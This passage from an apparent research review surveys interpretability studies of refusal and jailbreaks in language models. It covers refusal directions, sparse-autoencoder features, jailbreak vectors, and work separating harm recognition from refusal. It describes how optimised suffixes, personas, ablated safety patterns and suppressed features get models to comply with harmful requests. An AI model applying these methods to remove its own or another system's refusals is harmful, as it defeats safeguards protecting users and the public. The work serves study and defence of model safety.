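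Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each direction and measured refusals on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered models refused half of each group. At the strength used for the main results, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the harmless ones. This agreement means little, because a strong enough push towards refusal makes the model refuse nearly everything.

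Their results at moderate strength are more informative. The direction for crime led Gemma to refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person gave 100% and 66%, but at twice the strength. The two directions therefore offered nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. In one exception to this pattern, steering Qwen-7B along the direction for incomplete requests left its refusal rates at 50% for harmful prompts and 47% for harmless ones, about where they started.

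The choice of direction had a larger effect on the reason the model gave for refusing. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify Gemma's steered refusals. In a separate experiment, they ablated a single direction derived from safety refusals and counted how many of Gemma's original refusals of each kind remained. The table shows selected results from both experiments.

| Kind of request | Most common reason after steering along its direction | Refusals left after ablating the safety direction |
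|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | Safety or ethics, 88% | 0% |
| Hate speech | Safety or ethics, 72% | 0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | Safety or ethics, 100% | 6% |
| Treating the model as a person | Limited abilities, 100% | 45% |
| Asking for something unsupported | Limited abilities, 100% | 45% |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request, 76% | 34% |

The reasons given were less distinct in Llama and Qwen. To test whether the directions reflect the reason for refusal and not only the topic, Joad and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts to keep the topic but invite a refusal based on the model's limits. Steering Gemma along a direction built from the new prompts raised the number of such refusals from 6 to 26 out of 50. When asked about human taxidermy, for example, the steered model said that an AI couldn't perform physical actions, where before it had objected that the practice was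 illegal. Two of the six kinds of rewriting didn't have this effect.

The last column of the table is the study's best evidence for more than one mechanism, because the refusals that survive must depend on something besides the safety direction. But some of them may not depend on a refusal mechanism at all. If a user asks for a translation of a paragraph but forgets to include it, the model can only ask for it, and the classifier that Joad and colleagues used sometimes counts such requests for clarification as refusals.

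Ablating category-specific directions has given only weak evidence that different kinds of refusal use different mechanisms. Joad and colleagues report that these directions transfer poorly from one kind of refusal to another. But on Gemma, ablating the direction for hate speech removed only 1 of 163 refusals in the safety and over-refusal categories, which included hate speech itself. If ablating a direction hardly removes the refusals it came from, its failure to remove other refusals doesn't show that they use a different mechanism. The results also depended heavily on the choice of prompts. Two directions built from 32 harmful prompts each, drawn from the same data set, removed 2.5% and 96% of the same refusals.

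It is also unclear how well one direction can cover every kind of refusal. According to the main results, a direction built from an even mixture of all 11 kinds removes between 70 and 87% of refusals, depending on the model. In the detailed results, those figures belong to other selections of prompts, and the even mixtures average only 27 to 46%.

### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to investigate why such different directions have similar effects. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered. They kept the top 1,000 of 16,384 features in each of three layers of Gemma. In the middle layer, 893 features appeared in the lists for all 11 kinds. The others appeared in only some lists and tended to go with a particular subject or style,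 such as legal disclaimers.

On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of largely the same features. Steering along any of them activates enough of the shared features to cause a refusal, while the more specialised features affect how the model words it. Steering with an average of just ten of the top features also raised refusals, and features chosen at random had a much weaker effect. The trade-offs were less uniform in Llama, where the features for crime led the model to refuse 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones.

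The size of the shared core is uncertain. Few features are active at once, and Joad and colleagues measured them at only one token per prompt. The lists of 1,000 features may therefore include many that barely distinguish the two groups, and we could learn little about refusal from overlap among those. The features' meanings are also hard to determine. GPT-4 labelled one feature as harmful public messages based on the combined data, but as requests for unsupported media based on the data about the model's abilities.

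### Features that stay dormant until others are suppressed

If a model has backup mechanisms, rather than simply adding up fixed signals, removing one signal should activate a backup that partly replaces it. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found features that behave this way in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched for a small set of sparse-autoencoder features whose removal made the model comply. The search succeeded for 33% of the prompts on Gemma and 70% on Llama. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features made the model comply with only five prompts on Gemma and none on Llama.

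In the successful sets, 77 of Llama's 110 features and 1,656 of Gemma's 2,538 had been inactive on the prompts before anything was suppressed. When the researchers stopped suppressing these features, the number of successful jailbreaks fell from about 600 to 372 on Llama and from about 280 to 103 on Gemma, even though suppressing an inactive feature should make no difference. These features probably switch on once the others are suppressed and help restore the refusal. Researchers call this kind of compensation the hydra effect.

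The results from Llama make the compensation harder to interpret. After the researchers suppressed the active features, 74% of the dormant ones switched on, and about 97% of those did so at the marker that opens the text. The request comes after this marker, so activations there can't contain information about it, and the features that switched on there can't be backup detectors of harm. Their activation may instead be a side effect of suppressing features at the marker. It could still influence refusal, because activations at later tokens depend on those at the marker.

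In Gemma, the dormant features activated on a wider range of tokens, and there is some direct evidence that they affect refusal. When Prakash and colleagues forced them on at the opening marker and asked about the benefits of meditation, the model called meditation potentially harmful, and at higher values it refused to answer. The evidence of redundancy is therefore better in Gemma than in Llama, but the details depend on the autoencoder. Prakash and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts shared only about 30% of their features.

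### The circuits through which steering acts

If a single mechanism controls refusal, different refusal vectors should work through the same later parts of the model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested this with three vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The first was a difference-in-means vector, the second was trained to make refusal or compliance text more likely, and the third was trained to favour one of two contrasting responses. All three controlled refusal from the same layer, but their pairwise cosine similarities were only between 0.10 and 0.42.

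The researchers treated each model as a network of components in which each component's output feeds into later ones. They estimated how much each connection contributed to the effect of steering and kept the most important ones as a circuit. To test the circuit, they steered the model but reset every connection outside the circuit to its unsteered value. About 10% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of steering's effect on next-token scores.

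The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector recovered most of the effect of another. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%. Vectors that point in quite different directions can therefore act through nearly the same connections, as they would if they all fed into a single mechanism.

Cheng and colleagues also examined what steering changes inside the attention heads, adding a third model, Qwen3 8B. Holding the attention weights at their unsteered level reduced steering's effect by about 9% on average. Doing the same with the values, the information that the heads copy from each token, reduced it by 64%. Steering mostly changes what the heads copy and hardly affects which tokens they read from. A jailbreak prompt might work differently, since it adds tokens that can draw attention away from the harmful request.

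For some attention heads, the researchers identified which vocabulary words the steering vector's contribution made more likely. One head in Gemma consistently promoted words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", even for a vector that gave only meaningless tokens when converted to words directly. A vector that looks uninterpretable can therefore have a recognisable effect once a later head has processed it.

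The study doesn't include a vector for an unrelated behaviour, such as a change of tone, so some of the overlap could reflect the usual route from the chosen layer to the output for any steering vector. The three vectors also share a purpose and a starting layer, which makes a common route more likely. And the circuit that carries the effect of steering may not be the one that produces refusals in ordinary use.

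### Telling one control from several mechanisms

Distinct directions, cones and representational independence are all compatible with either account, because a single control can have many inputs. Selective ablation is a better test. If removing one direction stopped refusals of harmful requests but not refusals based on limited abilities, and removing another did the reverse, the two kinds of refusal would very probably have separate mechanisms. Joad and colleagues found partial evidence for the first half of this pattern but not the second, because removing the directions for limited abilities stopped almost no refusals of any kind on Gemma.

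Cheng and colleagues found that refusal vectors act through overlapping circuits, which favours a shared control. But they tested only three vectors and did not select them for independence. Repeating their analysis on representationally independent directions would be a harder test, because those directions seem the most likely to act through separate circuits.

For refusals of harmful requests, one control with several inputs fits the results best so far. It explains why ablating any one of many directions can be enough to stop refusal, why different directions give similar trade-offs, and why their effects pass through similar circuits. The dormant features in Gemma suggest that some inputs can partly replace others. Refusals for other reasons may rely on additional mechanisms. All the evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models may have more redundancy.

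Even if refusal has a single control, a jailbreak could work through an input to that control that the difference-in-means direction doesn't capture. To test whether a prompt can do this, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to suppress one of their representationally independent directions. The suffixes greatly reduced that direction's presence on harmful requests and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Since the researchers designed the suffixes for this purpose, the result shows that a prompt can suppress such a direction, but not that ordinary jailbreaks do.

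## What different jailbreaks have in common inside the model

Most experiments on refusal directions changed activations directly, whereas *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) studied the changes that jailbreak prompts cause. It compared models' activations on the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak. If very different attacks change the activations in a similar way, they may succeed for the same reason, and one defence may stop many of them.

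### Jailbreak vectors

Ball and colleagues tested 352 harmful prompts and 25 types of jailbreak on four open chat models from 2023 and early 2024: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. All four are fairly easy to jailbreak, which gave the researchers plenty of successful attacks to study. Most of the jailbreak types came from Wei and colleagues. The 25 types include personas, rules about style, unusual output formats, harmful requests placed among harmless tasks, and GCG suffixes.

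For each request $i$, they recorded the residual stream at a middle layer, at the last token of the instruction, once with the jailbreak and once without. The average difference over a set $D$ of requests is the jailbreak vector for type $j$:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\left(a_i^{jailbreak} - a_i^{plain}\right)$$

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to a single request and leaves the change that the type of jailbreak tends to produce. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) later published a revised version of the study at the EACL conference, with a 26th jailbreak and three Llama models that are harder to jailbreak. In that version, $D$ contains 282 requests, which leaves 70 for testing.

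They built vectors only for jailbreak types that often worked, between 12 and 14 for each of the original models. This left out light disguises such as dropping vowels, which succeeded less than 20% of the time. They had also excluded Base64 from the start. The results therefore cover few of the attacks that best fit mismatched generalisation.

### Separate clusters, similar directions

When Ball and colleagues plotted the individual differences along their two main axes of variation, each type of jailbreak formed its own cluster. This is expected for most types, because the same text surrounds every request. But the GCG suffixes also formed a cluster, even though each request had its own suffix. In the Vicuna models, related types, such as different personas or different style rules, also lay near each other. This pattern was weaker in Qwen and MPT.

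The jailbreak vectors were nevertheless similar. Every pair had a positive cosine similarity, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 in the 2024 version of the paper. The 2026 version reports averages of 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model. Two random vectors with thousands of coordinates would almost always have a similarity close to zero.

Different types of jailbreak can form separate clusters of activations even when their vectors are similar. For example, if one type moves activations by (7, 4) and another by (7, −4), the two sets of points end up 8 units apart on the second axis and form distinct clusters. But the vectors share a large first coordinate, and their cosine similarity is 0.51.

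Activations in language models tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated vectors can point in similar directions. To check whether this could explain the similarity between jailbreak vectors, Ball and colleagues built two control vectors. One came from translating the requests into Italian, which seldom jailbroke the models, and the other from the contrast between happy and sad statements. Both were less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to each other, although the gap was smaller in MPT.

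Many jailbreaks surround the request with a long set of instructions, but neither control does, so some of the similarity could come from the extra text. The data already included a better control, the reversed rules from Wei and colleagues, which match refusal suppression in length but succeeded less than 5% of the time on these four models. If the vector for the reversed rules were just as similar to the others, the similarity would have little to do with why jailbreaks succeed.

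### Stopping one attack with another's vector

Similar vectors might still have different effects, so Ball and colleagues tested the effects directly. For each type, they took 20 successful jailbreaks not used to build its vector. They subtracted each type's vector from the residual stream at every token. All the vectors had the same length, including a random one used as a control.

The success rate before steering was 100% by design. After steering, the average for each vector fell to between 0 and 14% across the four models, compared with 57 to 71% for the random vector. The 2026 version changes a few results slightly, but not these ranges. Vectors from readable prompts stopped GCG attacks, and vice versa. In the three models where Ball and colleagues tested the GCG vector, no jailbreaks succeeded after steering with it.

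Some failures don't show in the averages. On MPT, 11 of 20 attacks with style rules still succeeded against the vector for a prompt that asks for an encyclopedia article. The averages also overstate how well the random vector worked, because it sometimes broke the model. On Vicuna 13B, it stopped every attack of one type by making the model output only a line break. The jailbreak vectors usually made the model refuse directly.

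The method also worked on the Llama models, but the evidence is more limited because few of the jailbreaks succeeded on them. Ball and colleagues had only two or three jailbreak types and 37 to 50 successful examples per model. After steering, average success was between 0 and 5% on Llama-2 13B and Llama-3 8B, and between 9 and 18% on Llama-3.2 3B. With the random vector, average success was between 57 and 85%.

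Adding the vectors had the opposite effect. On 70 harmful requests with no jailbreak text, success rates were between 27 and 93%, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 0 to 19% for the random vector. A jailbreak vector can therefore do much of what the jailbreak text does. If it only identified the type of prompt, there would be no reason to expect that adding it would make the model comply.

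Subtraction also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, by up to 2.8 percentage points for Vicuna and MPT, up to 5 for the Llama models and 16 for Qwen. Qwen lost the most accuracy, but it was also the model on which steering had worked best, stopping almost every jailbreak. Ball and colleagues expect that better choices of steering strength and layer would reduce these losses. *NeuroArmor* (2026), a proposed defence, intervenes only when a prompt's activations are inconsistent with those of safe variants of the same prompt.

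### A drop in measured harmfulness

Ball and colleagues suspected that the vectors share a part because jailbreaks make a request look less harmful to the model. To test this, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with as few changes as possible. They averaged the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless versions to get a harmfulness vector, then measured how closely the activations on successful jailbreaks pointed along it.

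In most of the models, jailbreaks lowered the cosine similarity between the activations at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness vector. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT. When the researchers built the vector from all the tokens of the question instead of only the last, the drop remained, though it was weaker in models other than MPT.

Cosine similarity with the harmfulness vector can fall even if the signal for harm stays just as strong. Suppose harmfulness lies along the first coordinate and a plain request has the activation (6, 0), with a similarity of 1. If a jailbreak adds (0, 8), the activation becomes (6, 8) and the similarity falls to 0.6, but the score for harmfulness is still 6. The jailbreak vectors are better evidence that the signal weakened, because they had clearly negative similarities with the harmfulness vector, again except in MPT. A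 jailbreak vector is the average change in the activation, so in the other models the score must have fallen on average.

The size of the drop did not predict how often an attack succeeded. The largest drops came from two attacks that place the harmful request among harmless writing tasks, and these succeeded 79% and 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A persona attack on Qwen produced a smaller drop but succeeded 96% of the time. Ball and colleagues suggest that under some jailbreaks the model may still represent the request as harmful without this triggering a refusal, or its tendency to follow instructions may outweigh its tendency to refuse. Their test of the second idea, which used a helpfulness vector in Vicuna 13B, was inconclusive.

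The 2024 version calls this part of the work correlational. It measured harmfulness only on jailbreaks that succeeded, so the same drop could occur when jailbreaks fail.

### Successful and failed attempts

In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) compared how three kinds of attack change models' activations. They ran models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and reduced the activations at the last token to two dimensions. They called the direction from the centre of the harmful group to the centre of the harmless group the acceptance direction. They then measured where 100 other harmful requests lay along it before and after each kind of attack.

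The attacks were GCG; AutoDAN, which evolves a readable prompt by trial and selection; and PAIR, in which one language model rewrites prompts to break another. The table gives the average distance from the harmless centre for some of the combinations. The units differ between models, so distances can be compared only within a row or between attacks on the same model.

| Model and attack | Plain requests | Failed jailbreaks | Successful jailbreaks |
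|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, GCG | 85.0 | 72.6 | 45.5 |
| Llama-2 7B, PAIR | 85.0 | 37.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3 8B, GCG | 54.4 | 41.7 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 7B, PAIR | 71.5 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna 7B, PAIR | 14.5 | 15.7 | 17.2 |

In all three Llama models, and for every attack, successful jailbreaks lay closer on average to the centre of the harmless prompts than failed ones did. Some of these averages rest on very few cases, since PAIR succeeded only 6 times in 100 on Llama-2 7B and AutoDAN only once on Llama-3 8B. Lin and colleagues attribute an exception to this pattern in Gemma to its lack of explicit safety training, which left its harmful and harmless prompts poorly separated.

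Vicuna 7B is a more serious exception. Its plain harmful requests already lay closer to the harmless centre than to the harmful one, and GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 even though it moved them further from the harmless centre. Ball and colleagues found a drop in harmfulness in the same model, but they used a middle layer and Lin and colleagues used the last one, so the two studies may have measured different things.

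Distance from the harmless centre also does not explain success across attacks, even in Llama-2 7B. Failed PAIR prompts were closer to that centre, at 37.5, than successful GCG prompts, at 45.5. PAIR rewrites the request, so some of its prompts may actually have become less harmful, and Lin and colleagues count an answer to a different question as a failure. Movement towards the harmless centre therefore helps to distinguish success from failure within one kind of attack, but is a poor way to compare different kinds.

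Lin and colleagues tested whether the movement contributes to success by changing the goal of the GCG search to finding suffixes that push the activation along the acceptance direction. Success rose from 41% to 69% on Llama-2 7B and from 26% to 62% on Llama-2 13B, with smaller gains on Llama-3 8B and Gemma. The same change to AutoDAN helped little and lowered its success on Gemma from 60% to 46%, perhaps because AutoDAN depends more on random search than on steady progress towards a goal.

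The GCG results suggest that moving requests toward the harmless centre helps a jailbreak succeed, though a new suffix can also change much else in the model. They also show that this movement isn't enough on its own. On Llama-2 7B, failed suffixes from the modified search still brought requests to an average distance of 32.6 from the harmless centre, much closer than successful suffixes from the original search did.

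What jailbreaks have in common may also differ from model to model. Suffixes found by the modified search on Llama-2 7B worked on only 1% of requests to Llama-2 13B and 6% of requests to Llama-3 8B. Lin and colleagues conjecture that each model represents harmfulness differently.

### From a shared remedy to a shared mechanism

Ball and colleagues conclude that different types of jailbreak exploit a common mechanism, because subtracting one type's vector can stop the others from working. But the subtraction might simply push the model towards refusing.

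In the earlier example, the model refuses when the two coordinates of an activation add up to more than 5. A plain harmful request lies at (4, 3), so the model refuses it. One attack lowers the first coordinate by 3, giving (1, 3), and another lowers the second by 3, giving (4, 0). Both sums are 4, so both attacks work. The first attack's vector is (−3, 0). Subtracting it from the second attack's activation gives (7, 0), so the model refuses again, even though the two attacks changed different coordinates. Subtracting the same vector from a harmless request at (2, 1) gives (5, 1), so the model refuses that too.

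Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide evidence for this alternative in *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models*. They built a vector, which they call a safety pattern, without using any jailbreaks. They wrote 90 pairs of questions that differ in only a few words, one harmful and one harmless, and kept the pairs where the model refused the harmful question and answered the harmless one. They then averaged the differences in activations between the paired questions, keeping only the coordinates where the difference varied least from pair to pair, to leave out features tied to a particular subject.

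When Li and colleagues subtracted the safety pattern from Llama-2 7B, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 0.4% to 97%. The seven other models they tested also became much more compliant. In a test more relevant to jailbreaks, they added the pattern while Llama-2 7B processed 50 successful prompts from each of three attacks. The success rate fell from 100% to 16% for GCG, 10% for PAIR and 18% for ReNeLLM, which hides a reworded request inside another task.

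Ball and colleagues achieved similar reductions with jailbreak vectors, though on a different model and without a random control. A vector that contains no information about any jailbreak can stop several kinds of jailbreak, so a vector's success at stopping an attack is weak evidence that it captures how the attack works.

The 2026 version of the Ball study includes a more informative test of whether the jailbreak vectors stop attacks mainly by restoring measured harmfulness. If they do, they should work less well without the harmfulness direction. Ball and colleagues ablated that direction from each jailbreak vector and repeated the steering with the remainder. The table shows the average attack success rates that remained after steering.

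| Model | Full jailbreak vectors | Harmfulness component removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

Llama-3 8B is missing because its entry in the summary appears to repeat the figure for Llama-3.2 3B. The detailed results imply an average of about 19% for Llama-3 8B's vectors without the harmfulness component.

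In every model in the table except MPT, removing one component from the jailbreak vectors made them much less effective at stopping attacks but only slightly reduced their cosine similarities with each other. Most of the geometric similarity must therefore come from something other than that component. It could come from the extra text or from another effect that jailbreaks share. The vectors still worked better than the random vector after the removal, which is consistent with another shared effect.

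MPT might rely on a different mechanism, but the harmfulness vector may also be a poor measure in that model. In Ball and colleagues' examples, adding the vector to a harmless question made the other three original models refuse, while MPT gave a brief disclaimer and then answered. If MPT's refusals depend on a direction that this vector misses, removing the vector would leave most of the steering effect intact.

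The test narrows down what the steering does, but both explanations still predict its result. Adding the harmfulness vector makes most of these models refuse even harmless questions. Subtracting a jailbreak vector that points away from harmfulness has a similar effect, because it moves the activation towards harmfulness. Removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vector would make this shift smaller, whether or not the jailbreak had succeeded by reducing harmfulness.

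A more precise test would reverse only the change the jailbreak makes to the harmfulness score. If the plain request scores 7 along the harmfulness direction and the jailbreak lowers the score to 2, the experimenter would add back 5 at the same token and change nothing else. Ball and colleagues instead subtracted a vector of fixed length at every token, which could push the score well above that of any ordinary harmful request. If the matched correction restored refusals for one kind of attack but not another, the two attacks would work differently, even though the stronger intervention stops both. Applying the same correction to harmless requests inside the same jailbreak text would show how much it raises refusal in general.

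In most of these models, the types of jailbreak that work move activations away from harmfulness on average, although nobody designed most of them to do so. Personas, style rules and gibberish share this effect, but they could produce it through different earlier steps, such as hiding the dangerous words or drawing attention away from them.

It is also unclear what the harmfulness vector measures. Ball and colleagues computed it from the model's activity at the tag that closes the instruction, where Arditi and colleagues had found activity closely tied to refusal. They validated it by showing that it causes refusals, which supports calling it a refusal direction as much as a harmfulness direction. The drop they measured could mean that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or that it still does but is no longer about to refuse.

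## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

How to defend against a jailbreak depends on whether the model fails to detect the harm in a request or detects it and answers anyway. In the first case, training has to cover more ways of disguising harmful requests; in the second, it only has to strengthen the link between detecting harm and refusing.

Early results seemed to conflict on whether jailbreaks weaken a model's recognition of harm. According to Ball and colleagues, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) found that the chat model Vicuna could still accurately distinguish harmful from harmless instructions under effective jailbreaks, although the study tested only two types. Ball and colleagues tested many more types and found that successful jailbreaks lowered measured harmfulness in most of their models.

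Both findings could be true at once. Suppose harmless requests score 2 along some direction and harmful ones score 10, so a classifier draws its boundary at 6. If a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's score from 10 to 7, the classifier still labels the request as harmful. The more serious doubt is still whether Ball and colleagues' vector measures harmfulness or refusal.

### Harm at one token, refusal at another

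To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues studied harmful requests that the three models they tested answered, and harmless requests that the models refused. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that contain alarming words. Llama-3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy.

At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and separately for harmless requests that it answered. They then used cosine similarity to check which average the exceptions, harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused, were closer to. They did this at the last token of the instruction and again at the last template token, just before the reply.

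At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered mostly lay closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it refused mostly lay closer to the harmless average. At the last template token, these exceptions grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. This switch appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues also checked the tokens in between and two just before the end of the instruction. Requests grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at the last instruction token.

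The choice of data could explain part of this. XSTest also supplied some of the answered requests in the harmless average, so the refused requests may resemble that average in style. But style can't explain why the same requests switched groups a few tokens later.

Zhao and colleagues turned the comparison into a harm score, averaged over all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{harm} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^l, \mu^l_{harmful}) - \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{harmless})\right]$$

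Here $h^l$ is the activation at the last instruction token in layer $l$, and each $\mu^l$ is the average for one group. A positive score means the request lies closer to the harmful group. They calculated a refusal score the same way at the last template token, using the averages for refused and answered requests.

In Llama-2, the two scores generally rose and fell together, except when the model refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones. The harmless requests it refused had clearly negative harm scores, so these refusals didn't come from misreading the requests as harmful. Many of the harmful requests it answered had positive harm scores.

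### The harmfulness direction

Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama-2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of new requests had an average similarity with the refusal direction of 0.57 when the model refused and −0.14 when it answered.

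Low similarity alone doesn't show that the directions represent different properties. Zhao and colleagues computed both from largely the same kinds of requests, so the model might encode a single property differently at different tokens. The similarity also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the two directions in Llama-3.1 8B were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in late layers.

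Steering harmless requests along either direction can make a model refuse them. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, and the refusal direction did so 100% of the time. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a signal of harm may sometimes not be enough to trigger a refusal. To test whether the two directions do different things, they needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to opposite answers.

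### The reply-inversion test

In this test, the model judges a request instead of carrying it out. The prompt states what a user wants, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model usually says "No" when refusing and "Certainly" when agreeing, but here "No" means that the request is harmless.

Without steering, a model asked whether the question "How do I kill the lights in a room?" is harmful should answer "No". Steering along a direction that makes the question seem more harmful to the model should change the answer to "Certainly", while steering along one that only makes refusal words more likely should leave it at "No". An ordinary request can't distinguish the two directions, because the model would refuse in both cases.

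The two directions had opposite effects, as this reasoning predicts. In Qwen2, steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed its answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Steering away from refusal tended to produce "Certainly", even though the requests had not become more harmful.

When the model is asked whether a harmful request is harmful, the correct answer is "Certainly". Steering the model away from harmfulness changed its answer to "No", as if the request had become harmless, but steering it away from refusal did not. Zhao and colleagues found similar results in Llama-3 and with questions about wrongdoing and ethics instead of harm.

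Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of the request. The direction also causes refusals on ordinary requests, which would not happen if the direction simply made "Certainly" more likely whatever the question.

The comparison is weakened because the researchers steered different tokens in the two conditions, so some of the contrast might come from where they steered. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, but added the refusal direction to the whole prompt, including the template tokens where the model forms its answer. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect in Qwen2 when they added it only to the instruction. That result supports their argument, since adding the harmfulness direction to the instruction did change the model's judgement.

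Zhao and colleagues also had to adapt the question's wording to each model, because these small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request. The test shows that the two properties can be separate in these models, but not that they are separate in every model. They call their work an existence proof.

The harmfulness direction also varies with the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. The researchers repeated the reply-inversion test on requests from that category, using directions from different categories to steer away from harmfulness. At the best layer for each, the category's own direction and the one for adult content changed the answer to "No" every time. The direction for political campaigning did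 so only 32% of the time, and a direction averaged over all categories did so 52% of the time. A probe or vector built from one kind of harm may therefore miss another.

### How jailbreaks affect the two signals

Zhao and colleagues calculated both scores for three kinds of successful jailbreak: optimised suffixes, persuasive rewordings, and templates (many of them personas) into which the attacker inserts the request. They compared these scores with those for harmful requests that the model refused.

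Suffixes and templates generally made the refusal score negative, while the harm score often stayed high. In those cases, the model answered even though its activations at the end of the prompt still resembled those for harmful requests. Persuasion sometimes made the harm score negative too. This is plausible because persuasion rewrites the request, whereas a suffix or template leaves its words in place. In one example, a request to break into a government database became an exercise in planning a hypothetical breach to improve defences.

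As with PAIR, the rewritten request may really be less harmful than the original. To show that the model misjudged it, researchers would need to have people rate how harmful the rewritten request is, or check that the answer gives as much dangerous help as an answer to the original.

The difference between the two tokens may also explain much of the earlier disagreement. Ball and colleagues took their harmfulness vector from the tag that closes the instruction. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that activations there mainly reflect the coming reply. Ball and colleagues measured only jailbreaks that the model was about to answer, so the activations should have moved towards those of harmless requests even if the model still represented the jailbreaks as harmful. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about earlier studies that measured at the last token and interpreted similarity to harmless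 prompts as a sign that the model represented the jailbreak as harmless.

Token position probably isn't the whole explanation. Ball and colleagues found a weaker drop when they used a vector from all the tokens of the question. We would expect this if part of the original drop was a loss of refusal, but the drop that remained suggests that some jailbreaks also reduce the signal of harm. The studies also used different models and attacks, so the best check would be to run Ball and colleagues' jailbreaks on the models they used and measure at both tokens.

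### Separate features for harm and refusal

Sparse autoencoders can also be used to look for the separation between recognising harm and deciding to refuse. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used them to study Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. In each layer, they took the ten features closest to the refusal direction and estimated how much each contributed to the first word of a refusal. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they kept the 20 features with the largest estimated contributions across all layers.

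Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on the lists for all seven categories. Yeo and colleagues treated these as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Reversing the refusal features produced more harmful answers than reversing the harm features, even when the harm features came from the same category as the requests. In Llama, changing the harm features alone rarely stopped a refusal.

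Researchers tested whether harm features drive refusal features by reversing the harm features. This reduced the activity of the refusal features on the template tokens by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while reversing random sets of features 100 times as large reduced it by only 5% and 19%. The results suggest that the model first activates features for a specific kind of harm, often at the words that express it, and then activates more general refusal features at the end of the prompt.

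The labels are less certain than the effect. A feature that represents harm in general would appear on all seven lists, so this method would label it a refusal feature. All the candidates were also chosen from near the refusal direction, which excludes harm features that point elsewhere. Yeo and colleagues' harm features may therefore not correspond to Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction.

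To see how jailbreaks affect these features, Yeo and colleagues used harmful requests reworded to look innocent. They had GPT-4o turn each one back into a plainly harmful request and kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain version. The table shows how much less active the features were on the disguised version.

| Model | Disguised request | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
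|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Answered | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refused | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answered | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refused | 10% | 5% |

Refusal features would be expected to fall sharply when the model didn't refuse, so the harm features are more informative. In Llama, the harm features remained almost as active in successful jailbreaks, so the disguise mostly affected refusal. In Gemma, they lost about half of their activity, although the large differences came mainly from the final template tokens. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the rewording replaced the verbs that normally activate these features. Whether a model still detects harm therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the attack.

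Readable suffixes, which add a fictional or satirical framing to an unchanged request, reduced the activity of the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single word that presented the request as fiction accounted for much of the drop. Reversing the harm features after that word made little further difference. The word may have stopped the harm features from activating the refusal features, or the refusal features may already have been too weak to drop much further.

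*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) applies the distinction between recognising harm and refusing to individual attention heads.

### Attacks that weaken either signal

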